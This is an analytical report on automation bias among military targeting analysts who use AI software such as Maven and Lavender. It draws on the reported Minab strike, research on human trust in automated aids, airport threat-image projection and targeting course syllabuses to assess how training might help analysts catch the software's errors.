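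This is an official finding that verification failed, but it does not establish automation bias as the cause. The mission could have reached the same conclusion if analysts had trusted software too much, run out of time, or relied on an old record that no AI had processed.

A Pentagon inquiry apparently found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The headline puts far more of the blame on AI than the reported findings do. The public account of the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), although members of Congress had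 demanded its release in July.

A Chinese summary of the US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives more detail. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

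If this account is right, some staff trusted the software too much. They made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. If it did, following the recommendation was also a commission error.

The outdated record could have misled people even without AI. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, before Maven existed. RUSI's analysts attribute the Minab strike to human error caused by faulty historical data and a lack of diligence, probably made worse by cuts to the offices that worked to reduce civilian harm. This is compatible with the Pentagon's reported findings. The outdated record explains where the mistake came from, and over-reliance on Maven may be one reason nobody caught it. The public evidence does not show whether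 better-trained staff would have caught it, or whether the staff cuts mattered more.

Tempo is not a complete explanation either. More than six years passed between the analysts' correction and the strike, and a look at recent imagery could have revealed the football pitch. The number of old files that somebody needed to review before the war began may have been a bigger problem than a lack of time on the day. Training could have corrected the belief that Maven would flag outdated information, but it could not have connected the two databases.

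### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Press reports in 2024 described much faster approvals in Gaza, with Israeli officers often spending about 20 seconds on each person identified as a suspected militant by an AI system called Lavender. At that speed, one analyst could approve all 1,000 nominations in the invented example in less than six hours. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mistake, but it is far too little to look for independent evidence.

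The Israeli military disputes this, saying that its software only assists analysts, who must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues say reports that officers had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Talbert calls the reporting politically contested but thinks the pressures it describes are familiar from other settings.

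The dispute matters for training. If officers were supposed to check each target and stopped because the software was usually right, they were complacent, and training might have helped. If their commanders had decided that a high enough score from the software was sufficient, officers who approved targets quickly were doing what the rules required. Teaching them about automation bias would have changed little, because their commanders had already decided to accept the software's errors.

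Sometimes it is reasonable for an organisation to tell people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during carrier launches because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than even an elite pilot. But the Navy sees the result of every launch within seconds. Targeting staff rarely get such feedback, so they have a much weaker basis for deciding that a person's check adds nothing.

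### Options that analysts never see

Talbert argues that what he calls the "triage trap" is a deeper problem than automation bias. In automation bias, as he defines it, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left.

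The same could happen with explanations. Software might consider two uses for the warehouse at the edge of town, a rocket store and a food wholesaler, and show the analyst only the rocket store because it rates that more likely. An analyst who is told to be sceptical may look harder at the evidence for rockets without ever thinking of a wholesaler. Domain expertise offers some protection, because someone who knows what wholesale warehouses look like can think of that use unprompted. Expertise helps less when the software leaves out a whole target or location, because the analyst then has nothing on the screen to recognise or doubt.

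Headquarters narrowed their options long before AI. No commander in 2003 could read everything that 2,000 people had collected, and those people decided what to pass on. But a commander could ask them what they had left out and why. Talbert's argument therefore depends on whether the software keeps the rejected options and lets staff see them. He argues from experience and a few examples, and offers no experiment showing how often good options disappear.

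His main remedy is to require software to show competing explanations, alternative targets or its uncertainty, even when this takes longer. He also suggests separating the person who finds a target from the one who authorises the attack, and having the decision-maker explain in one sentence why the target qualifies. He argues that questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because people will approve by default if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one.

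Talbert also proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment. The evidence for judging first suggests hiding the recommendation too. Talbert accepts that people under pressure will find ways around such rules or follow them only as a formality.

### What training can change

Training and expertise can make a large difference even when time is short. In the invented example, suppose the analysts' 20-minute checks had found only 60% of the faults. They would have found about seven wrong nominations, and training that made their checks perfect would have raised this to 12. If greater expertise also let them finish a check in ten minutes, they could check 480 nominations and find 24 wrong ones. If they also knew about the refrigerated lorries and checked those first, they would find about 38 of the 50. Knowing which nominations to check first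 may be the most valuable of these improvements, and it is also the easiest to teach if somebody has found the software's weak spots.

Even these analysts would approve 12 wrong nominations, because more than half of the queue would still be unchecked. They could avoid that by approving only what they had checked. Training can teach analysts to mark a file "not checked" instead of approving it, but a commander has to accept the delay.

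Kahn warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, but she thinks armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage automation bias because they have so much control over how their people train and work and how they test their systems. That control can also work against checking. An analyst who spends 20 minutes on each file finishes 24 in a shift, while a colleague who spends 4.8 minutes on each finishes 100. If their commander judges them by the number of files completed, the careful analyst will look only about a quarter as productive. Talbert writes of software design that "No interface can preserve judgment if institutional incentives punish its exercise," and this applies equally to training.

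## How long does training last, and can it be renewed on the job?

A course can make an analyst check the software's nominations, but the analyst then works for months with software that is nearly always right. Both the habit of checking and the skill that makes checking worthwhile could fade in that time.

### How trust returns after a failure

Manzey's group in Berlin describes two opposing feedback loops. In one, each correct recommendation raises people's trust in an automated aid, and they check it less and less because nothing goes wrong. In the other, a failure lowers their trust and they check more.

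Manzey and colleagues looked for both loops in 44 of the 88 people in their experiment. These 44 students received 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours before the final false one, and half of them had also seen the aid fail at the start. They all regularly rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale.

The early failure cut students' trust sharply, and their trust was still low after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the failure. The false diagnosis at the end reduced these students' trust again, but by less than the early failure had. Among students who had seen no early failure, trust rose for the first 90 minutes, and then the aid's first mistake pushed it slightly below where it had started.

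The students who had seen the early failure kept checking carefully even as their trust recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. A command therefore can't tell whether training has worn off by asking analysts how much they trust the software.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people check an aid less after it has repeatedly been right. Students who had seen no early failure came to trust the aid more, but their checking of essential readings did not measurably decline. Their recent training had warned them to check every diagnosis, and two hours may have been too short for that habit to fade. In the group's sleep experiment, some students did check less and less as correct diagnoses accumulated, so an aid's success may reduce checking only in some people.

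The Berlin group tested another set of people a week after training, but analysts may use the same software for years. Analysts also rarely learn about the software's errors. If 20 successes offset one failure for them too, an analyst who heard about every error would stay about as wary as before with software that is right 95% of the time. Such software makes 19 correct nominations for each wrong one. Software that is right 99% of the time makes 99, so the analyst would become less wary. An analyst who never hears about errors will count even the wrong nominations as successes.

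### Can analysts lose the skill they need?

Even a wary analyst needs the skill to see what is wrong with a nomination. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

A 2025 study in Poland measured how often 19 doctors found at least one adenoma when working without AI. Sánchez reports that the rate fell from 28.4% before they began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards, across 1,443 procedures. If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, not as proof.

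A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

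| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed reliably from its rate before. However, the experienced doctors' true rate afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also does not rule out a loss of skill in finding smaller polyps. And the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

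The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Analysts would be more like the Polish doctors, since they would normally have to spot the software's mistakes while using it every day.

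Two other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others that found no decline in doctors' unaided detection, although growing experience could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

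The Berlin group's results suggest that people keep the skills they still practise. In an experiment with 56 students, Manzey and colleagues compared aids that did different amounts of the work, then had everyone work by hand again. Students who had used an aid were as good at finding faults as those who had never had one, probably because they had kept practising by checking its diagnoses. But unlike the others, students whose aid had also carried out the repairs did not improve at controlling the system by hand.

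By the same reasoning, an analyst who tests each nomination against independent evidence still practises identifying buildings, while one who mostly approves nominations does not. If the software takes over target development, even a careful checker may lose other skills, such as finding sources or considering what else a building might be used for. The loss could be greater than in colonoscopy, where doctors using AI still steer the camera and look at the bowel. Recruits who join after the software is introduced may never learn these skills.

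A command could have analysts develop a few targets each month without the software. This would give them practice and show whether their unaided work was getting worse, which would be hard to tell from their results with the software. The colonoscopy studies do not show how many such targets would be enough.

### Why people miss what they rarely see

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a mock baggage search in which people's miss rate was four times as high when the items they were looking for appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of the items they search for when those items appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

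This is partly because people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they do not expect to see, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real threats. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also decide sooner that nothing is there and look directly at fewer objects.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals, despite their experience, also failed to detect fake identity cards when these were rare. How often each particular kind of item appears matters too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

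An analyst checking nominations is looking for wrong ones, which are rare. If the same effect applies here, better software will make the remaining errors harder to catch, even for an analyst who opens every file. An analyst who is good at spotting mislabelled lorries could still miss a kind of error that comes up once a year.

### Planted weapons at airports

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, so that screeners see threats more often. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by Broadbent that people had often suggested inserting artificial signals to help radar monitors. *Threat Image Projection*, a web page by the US airport security agency TSA, describes the daily use of such tests.

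In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat image into 2.9% of bag scans, giving nearly 1.2 million tests. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it had been inserted. If it had, the screener examined the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

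Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Across 1,184 of these tests, screeners found 79% of the items. A screener one standard deviation above average on planted images would be expected to find roughly 85%.

This shows that planted images can measure skill, but not that they improve it, because the study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them. Average scores on the planted images rose over the four years, but screeners may just have learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, but many of the rest may have stayed in use for years.

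Experiments provide some evidence that people miss fewer rare threats after short bursts of frequent threats with feedback. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues that Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a weapon. The researchers interrupted the search with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained weapons, and told people during the bursts whether they were right. People then missed no larger a share of the rare weapons than of the common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. Two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who check for cervical cancer, found that bursts improved this ability. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

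Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by planting threats throughout. Students searched for hidden letters in one experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in another. With the plants, 44% of the images contained what they were looking for, compared with 4% without them. In both experiments, hits and false alarms seemed to rise together, and there was only weak evidence that students had become better at telling images that contained a target from those that didn't. In the first experiment, students with plants also took longer to decide that an image was clear, averaging 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. However, they searched each ordinary image alone, while students without plants worked in pairs, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the plants.

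### What planted nominations would require

Maguire and Dunn evaluated the use of planted threats for the US Federal Aviation Administration, on an airport screening machine that raises its own alarms. Its users had to distinguish real explosives from harmless bags that had set it off. This is the closest airport parallel to targeting, where an analyst must decide which of the software's nominations to believe. A command could plant nominations that it knows to be false and tell analysts after each one whether they had caught it.

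This would give analysts the feedback they usually lack. It would also expose analysts who approve nominations without opening the files, because they would approve the false ones too. Most experiments on automation bias can't measure this behavior.

The greatest danger of planting false targets is that someone might attack one. If an airport screener misses a planted picture of a gun, the system can delete it and nothing dangerous has got through. But if an analyst approves a planted nomination, it could reach the people who assign weapons. If a command planted 30 a day and failed to remove one in every 10,000, it would miss about one a year. Later reviewers might not catch it, since they mostly take the identification as given.

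The safest method would be to show the planted nomination only on the analyst's screen and never write it to the target database. The software would withdraw it as soon as the analyst made a decision, and a separate lock would stop anyone from assigning a weapon to it. Even then, an analyst might phone another agency about the building, and someone there might open a real file. A practice queue separate from live operations would avoid these risks, but analysts would know they were being tested and would probably check more carefully than usual.

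Making planted test items realistic conflicts with safety. The weapon images planted in airport X-ray scans often look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 34% of the images contained visible flaws or unlikely scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws may matter little at airports. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that removing poorly aligned items would raise the share of planted threats that screeners miss only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

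A nomination is much harder to fake, because it may rest on a dozen reports in several databases. An analyst who looks up an invented warehouse and finds no trade register entry or older imagery will realize it is a test. A command could instead falsely label a real food wholesaler as a rocket store, so that the evidence against the label would be genuine. But that would put a real civilian building in a targeting queue, and people could be killed if it were not removed.

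The command would also have to score wrong rejections, so that analysts could not do well just by rejecting more nominations. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms properly because the airport's system recorded only total rejections, many of them for items such as oversized liquids. Some airport systems can show complete recorded images of harmless bags as well as dangerous ones. A command could likewise plant old nominations that later proved correct, such as a store where troops found rockets. Realism would then matter less, because an analyst who recognised a test would still not know whether to approve it.

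Feedback could mislead analysts too. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who learns that a suspected threat was not planted may wrongly assume the bag is safe. An analyst who doubts a nomination and learns that it is not a test might likewise assume the nomination is sound. The feedback would have to make clear that the analyst's doubt still needs investigating.

Analysts would spend little time on the tests. In the earlier example, ten analysts can fully check 240 nominations in a shift. If 3% of these were planted, they would lose about seven real checks. If 5% of real nominations are wrong and a full check catches 60% of the faults, the tests would make up for the lost checks by raising that catch rate to 62%. Making the planted nominations could take far longer. At four hours each, seven new ones a shift would take 28 hours, more than a third of the team's time. Reusing them would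 save work, but analysts would start to recognise them.

Scores would give a useful measure of the team's performance long before they did so for any one analyst. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, but an average of 214 were needed to reach the reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual. An analyst who checks 24 nominations a shift would need about 140 shifts to receive 100 planted ones. The ten analysts together would receive 100 in about 14 shifts, enough to estimate the team's detection rate to within about ten percentage points.

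These tests would mainly renew the habit of questioning nominations. To practise noticing what the software has failed to flag, analysts would need files from which someone had removed a known warning, such as an alert about a clinic next door. Removing a warning from a live file would be too dangerous, so they would need to practise on a separate copy.

The research on planted threats covers airports and medical screening, and doesn't establish whether any armed force already plants false nominations. A force that did would have reason to keep the details from its analysts, since the tests work best when people can't tell which nominations are planted.

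## What do armed forces require and teach now?

Many governments have promised to train their forces against automation bias, but the promises do not specify what the training should contain or how to tell whether it worked. The main US directive on autonomous weapons also does not cover the software that targeting analysts use.

### What governments have promised

The clearest promise of training is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote a passage under which states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The passage is broad enough to cover both the analyst who checks a target nomination and the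 officer who approves it.

The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty. The summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) describes some of its terms as requirements, but the text itself, which appears in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, uses "should". A state could claim to have met its commitment even if it gave its analysts only a ten-minute briefing.

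The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have produced a weaker clause. A provisional text from May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Those measures could be training, a better display or slower approvals. Negotiators may have changed the wording since. The clause may not apply to software that only recommends targets to a person, because the talks concern autonomous weapons.

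The same limit matters more in the United States, where the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is binding on the armed forces. The directive requires regular training for operators and realistic testing, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026). But it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. The directive's training rules therefore protect against mistakes by the crew of an automated weapon, but not by an analyst using Maven. Other rules may still require training for Maven's users.

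The directive may soon change, or may have changed already. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met its September deadline.

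An update to the directive could extend it to targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system and needs regulation and training to match. An update could also weaken the existing rules. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risk that an update would shorten testing. Shorter testing would also harm training, because testing is one of the few ways instructors can learn which mistakes the software makes before analysts have to catch them.

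Britain's rules are worded differently from America's but are similarly unclear about how much human involvement is enough. An article on The Cove, a professional-development site for the Australian Army, compares the American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", with the British one, "appropriate human oversight", from the 2024 policy Joint Service Publication 936. An analyst who approves a nomination after 20 seconds has exercised some judgment and some oversight, but neither phrase makes clear whether it was enough. The article ends with five draft procedures for units to adapt, because Australia's formal doctrine has yet to supply any.

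### Ten days in Virginia Beach

The Joint Targeting School in Virginia trains people from all the US services, other government agencies and allied forces. Its main course lasts ten days. The August edition of its *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) allots the course about 64 hours, including 25 one-hour lessons and 19 hours of practical exercises. Students spend one hour each on the law of war, target development, and how targets get onto lists, including vetting and validation. They practise nominating and ranking targets, then spend seven hours preparing a briefing in which they ask a commander to approve their recommendations. They need 80% on each of two exams and may retake one.

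None of the 25 lesson descriptions mentions AI, Maven or automation bias. The Joint Targeting School's February edition lists the same lessons. In April, between the two editions, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that could lead to a larger role for AI in choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The school reviews its lessons when the doctrine behind them changes, so instructors may have added something about AI to an existing lesson.

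The school also has a rule that instructors do not give students the answers to practical exercises, because they want students to work together and reach their own decisions. That may suit a planning exercise with several good solutions, but it would make it harder to teach students about machine error. The Berlin students who practised with missed alarms got feedback after each run. Without feedback, a student who approved a false nomination would find approving it easy and would not learn that it was false.

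The course prepares people for staff jobs in large headquarters, so most analysts may learn their job elsewhere. It spends little time on building target folders, which DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst* describes as part of the analyst's job. The school is also far too small to train everyone who uses Maven, which had 20,000 active users by 2025, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. With 30 seats in a class and a new class every two weeks all year, it would need more than 25 years to teach that many people. Many of those users do not work on targets, but most training on Maven would still have to happen elsewhere.

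### A qualification that leaves out the software

Analysts who estimate collateral damage need a formal qualification. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) describes a five-day course of about 40 hours. Students work through 28 practical problems and need 80% on both a practical and a written exam. Anyone who fails either exam has to repeat the whole course.

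The last lesson is a one-hour introduction to a program that automates the estimates. It comes after the exams and does not count towards the qualification, because some schools have limited software. An analyst can therefore qualify without showing that they would notice a wrong automated estimate. Teaching the method first still has an advantage, because students can compare the program's estimates with their own.

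This course would be an unusually good place to add a drill on civilians the software missed. Schools run by the US services, two US commands, NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same lessons in the same order, so one new exercise could reach all of them. The Joint Targeting School audits and accredits the American schools.

The Joint Targeting School already builds teaching around particular software when a job requires it. Students on its *Joint Targeting Weaponeering Applications Course* (2026) learn to match weapons to targets with the latest approved version of a planning program.

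### Missing from the syllabus, or missing from view?

These syllabuses show a gap in only one school's published lessons, so the US armed forces may still teach about automation bias. The staff course has five hours of guest lectures and tours, plus six hours of professional reading and discussion, any of which could cover AI. Its lessons can also include material classified up to Secret, which a public syllabus would not describe.

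A 2025 Army guide to data for commanders and staffs lists automation bias among seven kinds of bias, according to Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the Army's Command and General Staff School. West Point also teaches all its cadets about working with AI. But an entry in a guide is closer to the short warnings that researchers have tested, with mixed results, than to practice at catching errors.

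The joint school's syllabuses do not cover what users learn when their unit receives Maven, or what the services teach in their own targeting courses. It would be most useful to know whether any force runs exercises in which the AI is deliberately made to give wrong answers. The practical exercises in the two editions of the staff course do not appear to involve AI. Talbert's hotel exercise came closer, because the AI missed a disguised person, but it may not have been meant to teach analysts about the software's failures. A force that did stage such failures might keep them secret, since a list of the errors its analysts tend to miss would help an enemy.

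### What outside experts and instructors want

In their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, clearer communication from the software's makers and regular reviews of an organisation's policies as its technology changes. As an example of what goes wrong without such standards, they cite Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. Tesla sent out a software update with more alerts to keep drivers attentive. The update came with written notes, which drivers could ignore, but no training or test.

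An analyst could be in much the same position after an update to Maven. If the new version confuses different objects from the old one, the analyst may focus on the wrong files because of what they learned about the old version. A qualification would therefore have to expire when the software changed substantially, not just after a fixed number of years. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems. An analyst who moves from a headquarters with good data to one with poor data might do the same.

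Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn a list of ways advanced AI can fail. An enemy might corrupt the data used to train it or feed it false sensor readings. The software might also favour low-value targets because they are easier to confirm, or produce low estimates of civilian harm because its users prefer them.

Technical staff could use the whole list, but analysts could use only part of it. An analyst can check whether an estimate of civilian harm leaves out nearby houses, but cannot tell from a target folder that somebody tampered with the model. The trials of warnings suggest that analysts will benefit most from learning about errors that leave visible signs in the folder.

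The same memo proposes that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, a single full check of each would take 42 analysts one shift. The rule would protect people only if the command provided enough analysts or accepted fewer targets. Otherwise, analysts could comply only by making each review very short.

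Drawing on Aristotle, Ringquist and Thompson argue that officers develop judgment by exercising it, and that repeatedly deferring to software can weaken it even when the software is right. They want training with AI to include training against over-reliance, and they want staff to learn planning both with and without AI. They offer no experimental evidence, but their proposal to teach planning both ways fits the Berlin group's finding that people kept the skills they went on practising.

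Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would rely more on experience. They recommend putting new decision-support systems into command centres during real operations, partly to develop more experienced users. Those users would probably become faster and find problems that the developers had not expected. But they would not necessarily get better at catching wrong target nominations without feedback on which ones were wrong.

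### A course that stages the failures

These proposals cover what people should know in more detail than what they should practise. An exercise based on the research could give learners 40 nominations, eight of them wrong. For each one, they would look at the imagery and record what they thought it showed before seeing the software's label. After they made a final decision, an instructor would tell them whether it was right. They would receive one score for the wrong nominations they stopped and another for the right ones they delayed.

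Researchers have tested most of these ideas separately, though not on targeting analysts.

| Part of the course | What experiments have found | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the software's answer | People relied on the advice less and decided more accurately | Analysts would keep doing this when software had already chosen the building |
| Practising with staged errors and feedback | Engineering students overlooked fewer missed alarms and, in another experiment, followed fewer false diagnoses | It works for professionals and lasts for months |
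| Separate drills for different errors | Practice with missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more, and the reverse | Targeting needs four separate drills |
| Learning the software's weak spots | A text about one known weakness reduced over-reliance | Instructors can find the weak spots of targeting software in time |
| Scoring both kinds of error | Researchers can measure both | Seeing both scores makes analysts better at telling right nominations from wrong ones |

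The eight wrong nominations would include two of each of the following kinds.

| Failure | What the software shows | What the learner should find |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified object | A food wholesaler's warehouse with the label "rocket store" | Daytime photographs of food crates |
| Stale record | A barracks, based on an eight-year-old file | Recent imagery of a playground, held in another database |
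| Wrong coordinate | A real rocket store, with a position that falls on the house next door | A mismatch between the position and the building in the best imagery |
| Missed civilian presence | A real target with no warnings | A clinic that has opened in the next building |

Domain expertise should help analysts most in catching misidentified objects. It does little to catch wrong coordinates, because an analyst could correctly identify a rocket store and still direct the bomb to a neighbouring building. This drill would test whether analysts still check the position when the software has supplied a precise one.

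The stale record is the hardest to stage well. If the new imagery is in the same folder as the old file, learners only have to compare two dates. A realistic drill would put the new imagery in a separate system, as reportedly happened with the correction before the Minab strike, and give learners access to both systems. It should also include some old records that are still correct, or learners may reject everything old.

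To find the missed clinic, the learner has to look around every target, including the many with no clinic nearby. The Berlin experiments support practising this search separately from spotting false labels, but they do not show whether practice with a false label would also help with a stale record or a wrong coordinate. If it does, a command might be able to combine some of the drills.

### How many errors, and at what speed?

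Eight wrong nominations in 40, or 20%, is the same proportion as in the Berlin practice on missed alarms and well below the 50% that may have discouraged the hotel-review workers from following good advice. But it is far above the 5% in the earlier example, so instructors would have to tell learners the software's real error rate and finish with a longer session in which errors were rare. They would also need new cases regularly, since Hawley and Mares found that trainees start to recognise old ones.

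At 20 minutes each, full checks of the 40 nominations would take a little over 13 hours. That would fit into the 19 hours of practical exercises in the joint staff course, but it would displace most of them.

Learners should also practise at the speed they will face. Ringquist and Thompson report that in 2025 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour to select or dismiss targets. Twenty people sharing that work would each have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody could search a second database in that time, so the useful skill would be choosing which files to check fully and marking the rest "not checked". No one has tested whether practising this would improve analysts' choices.

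### Why 80% would be the wrong pass mark

Both the school's courses use a pass mark of 80%. On this exercise, a learner who approved all 40 nominations without looking at them would get 32 right, or exactly 80%, and pass. A command would need two separate standards, such as stopping at least six of the eight wrong nominations and holding up no more than three of the 32 right ones.

Instructors could record the learner's judgment before and after the software's advice, as the West Point experiment did. They could then distinguish a learner who misread the imagery from one who read it correctly but changed the answer to follow wrong advice. A learner who misread the imagery needs more practice with imagery, while one who followed wrong advice may need more practice with the software's errors. Instructors should count good advice as rejected only when the learner's first answer was wrong.

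Eight errors would still be too few to certify anyone. A learner who normally catches only half of wrong nominations would catch at least six of the eight about one time in seven, by luck. A learner who normally catches 80% would catch fewer than six about one time in five. With two examples of each failure, instructors could tell even less about whether someone was good with stale records but poor with coordinates. They could use the scores to show learners what they had missed, but a command would need many more tests, such as false nominations planted over several months, before using scores to decide who was qualified.
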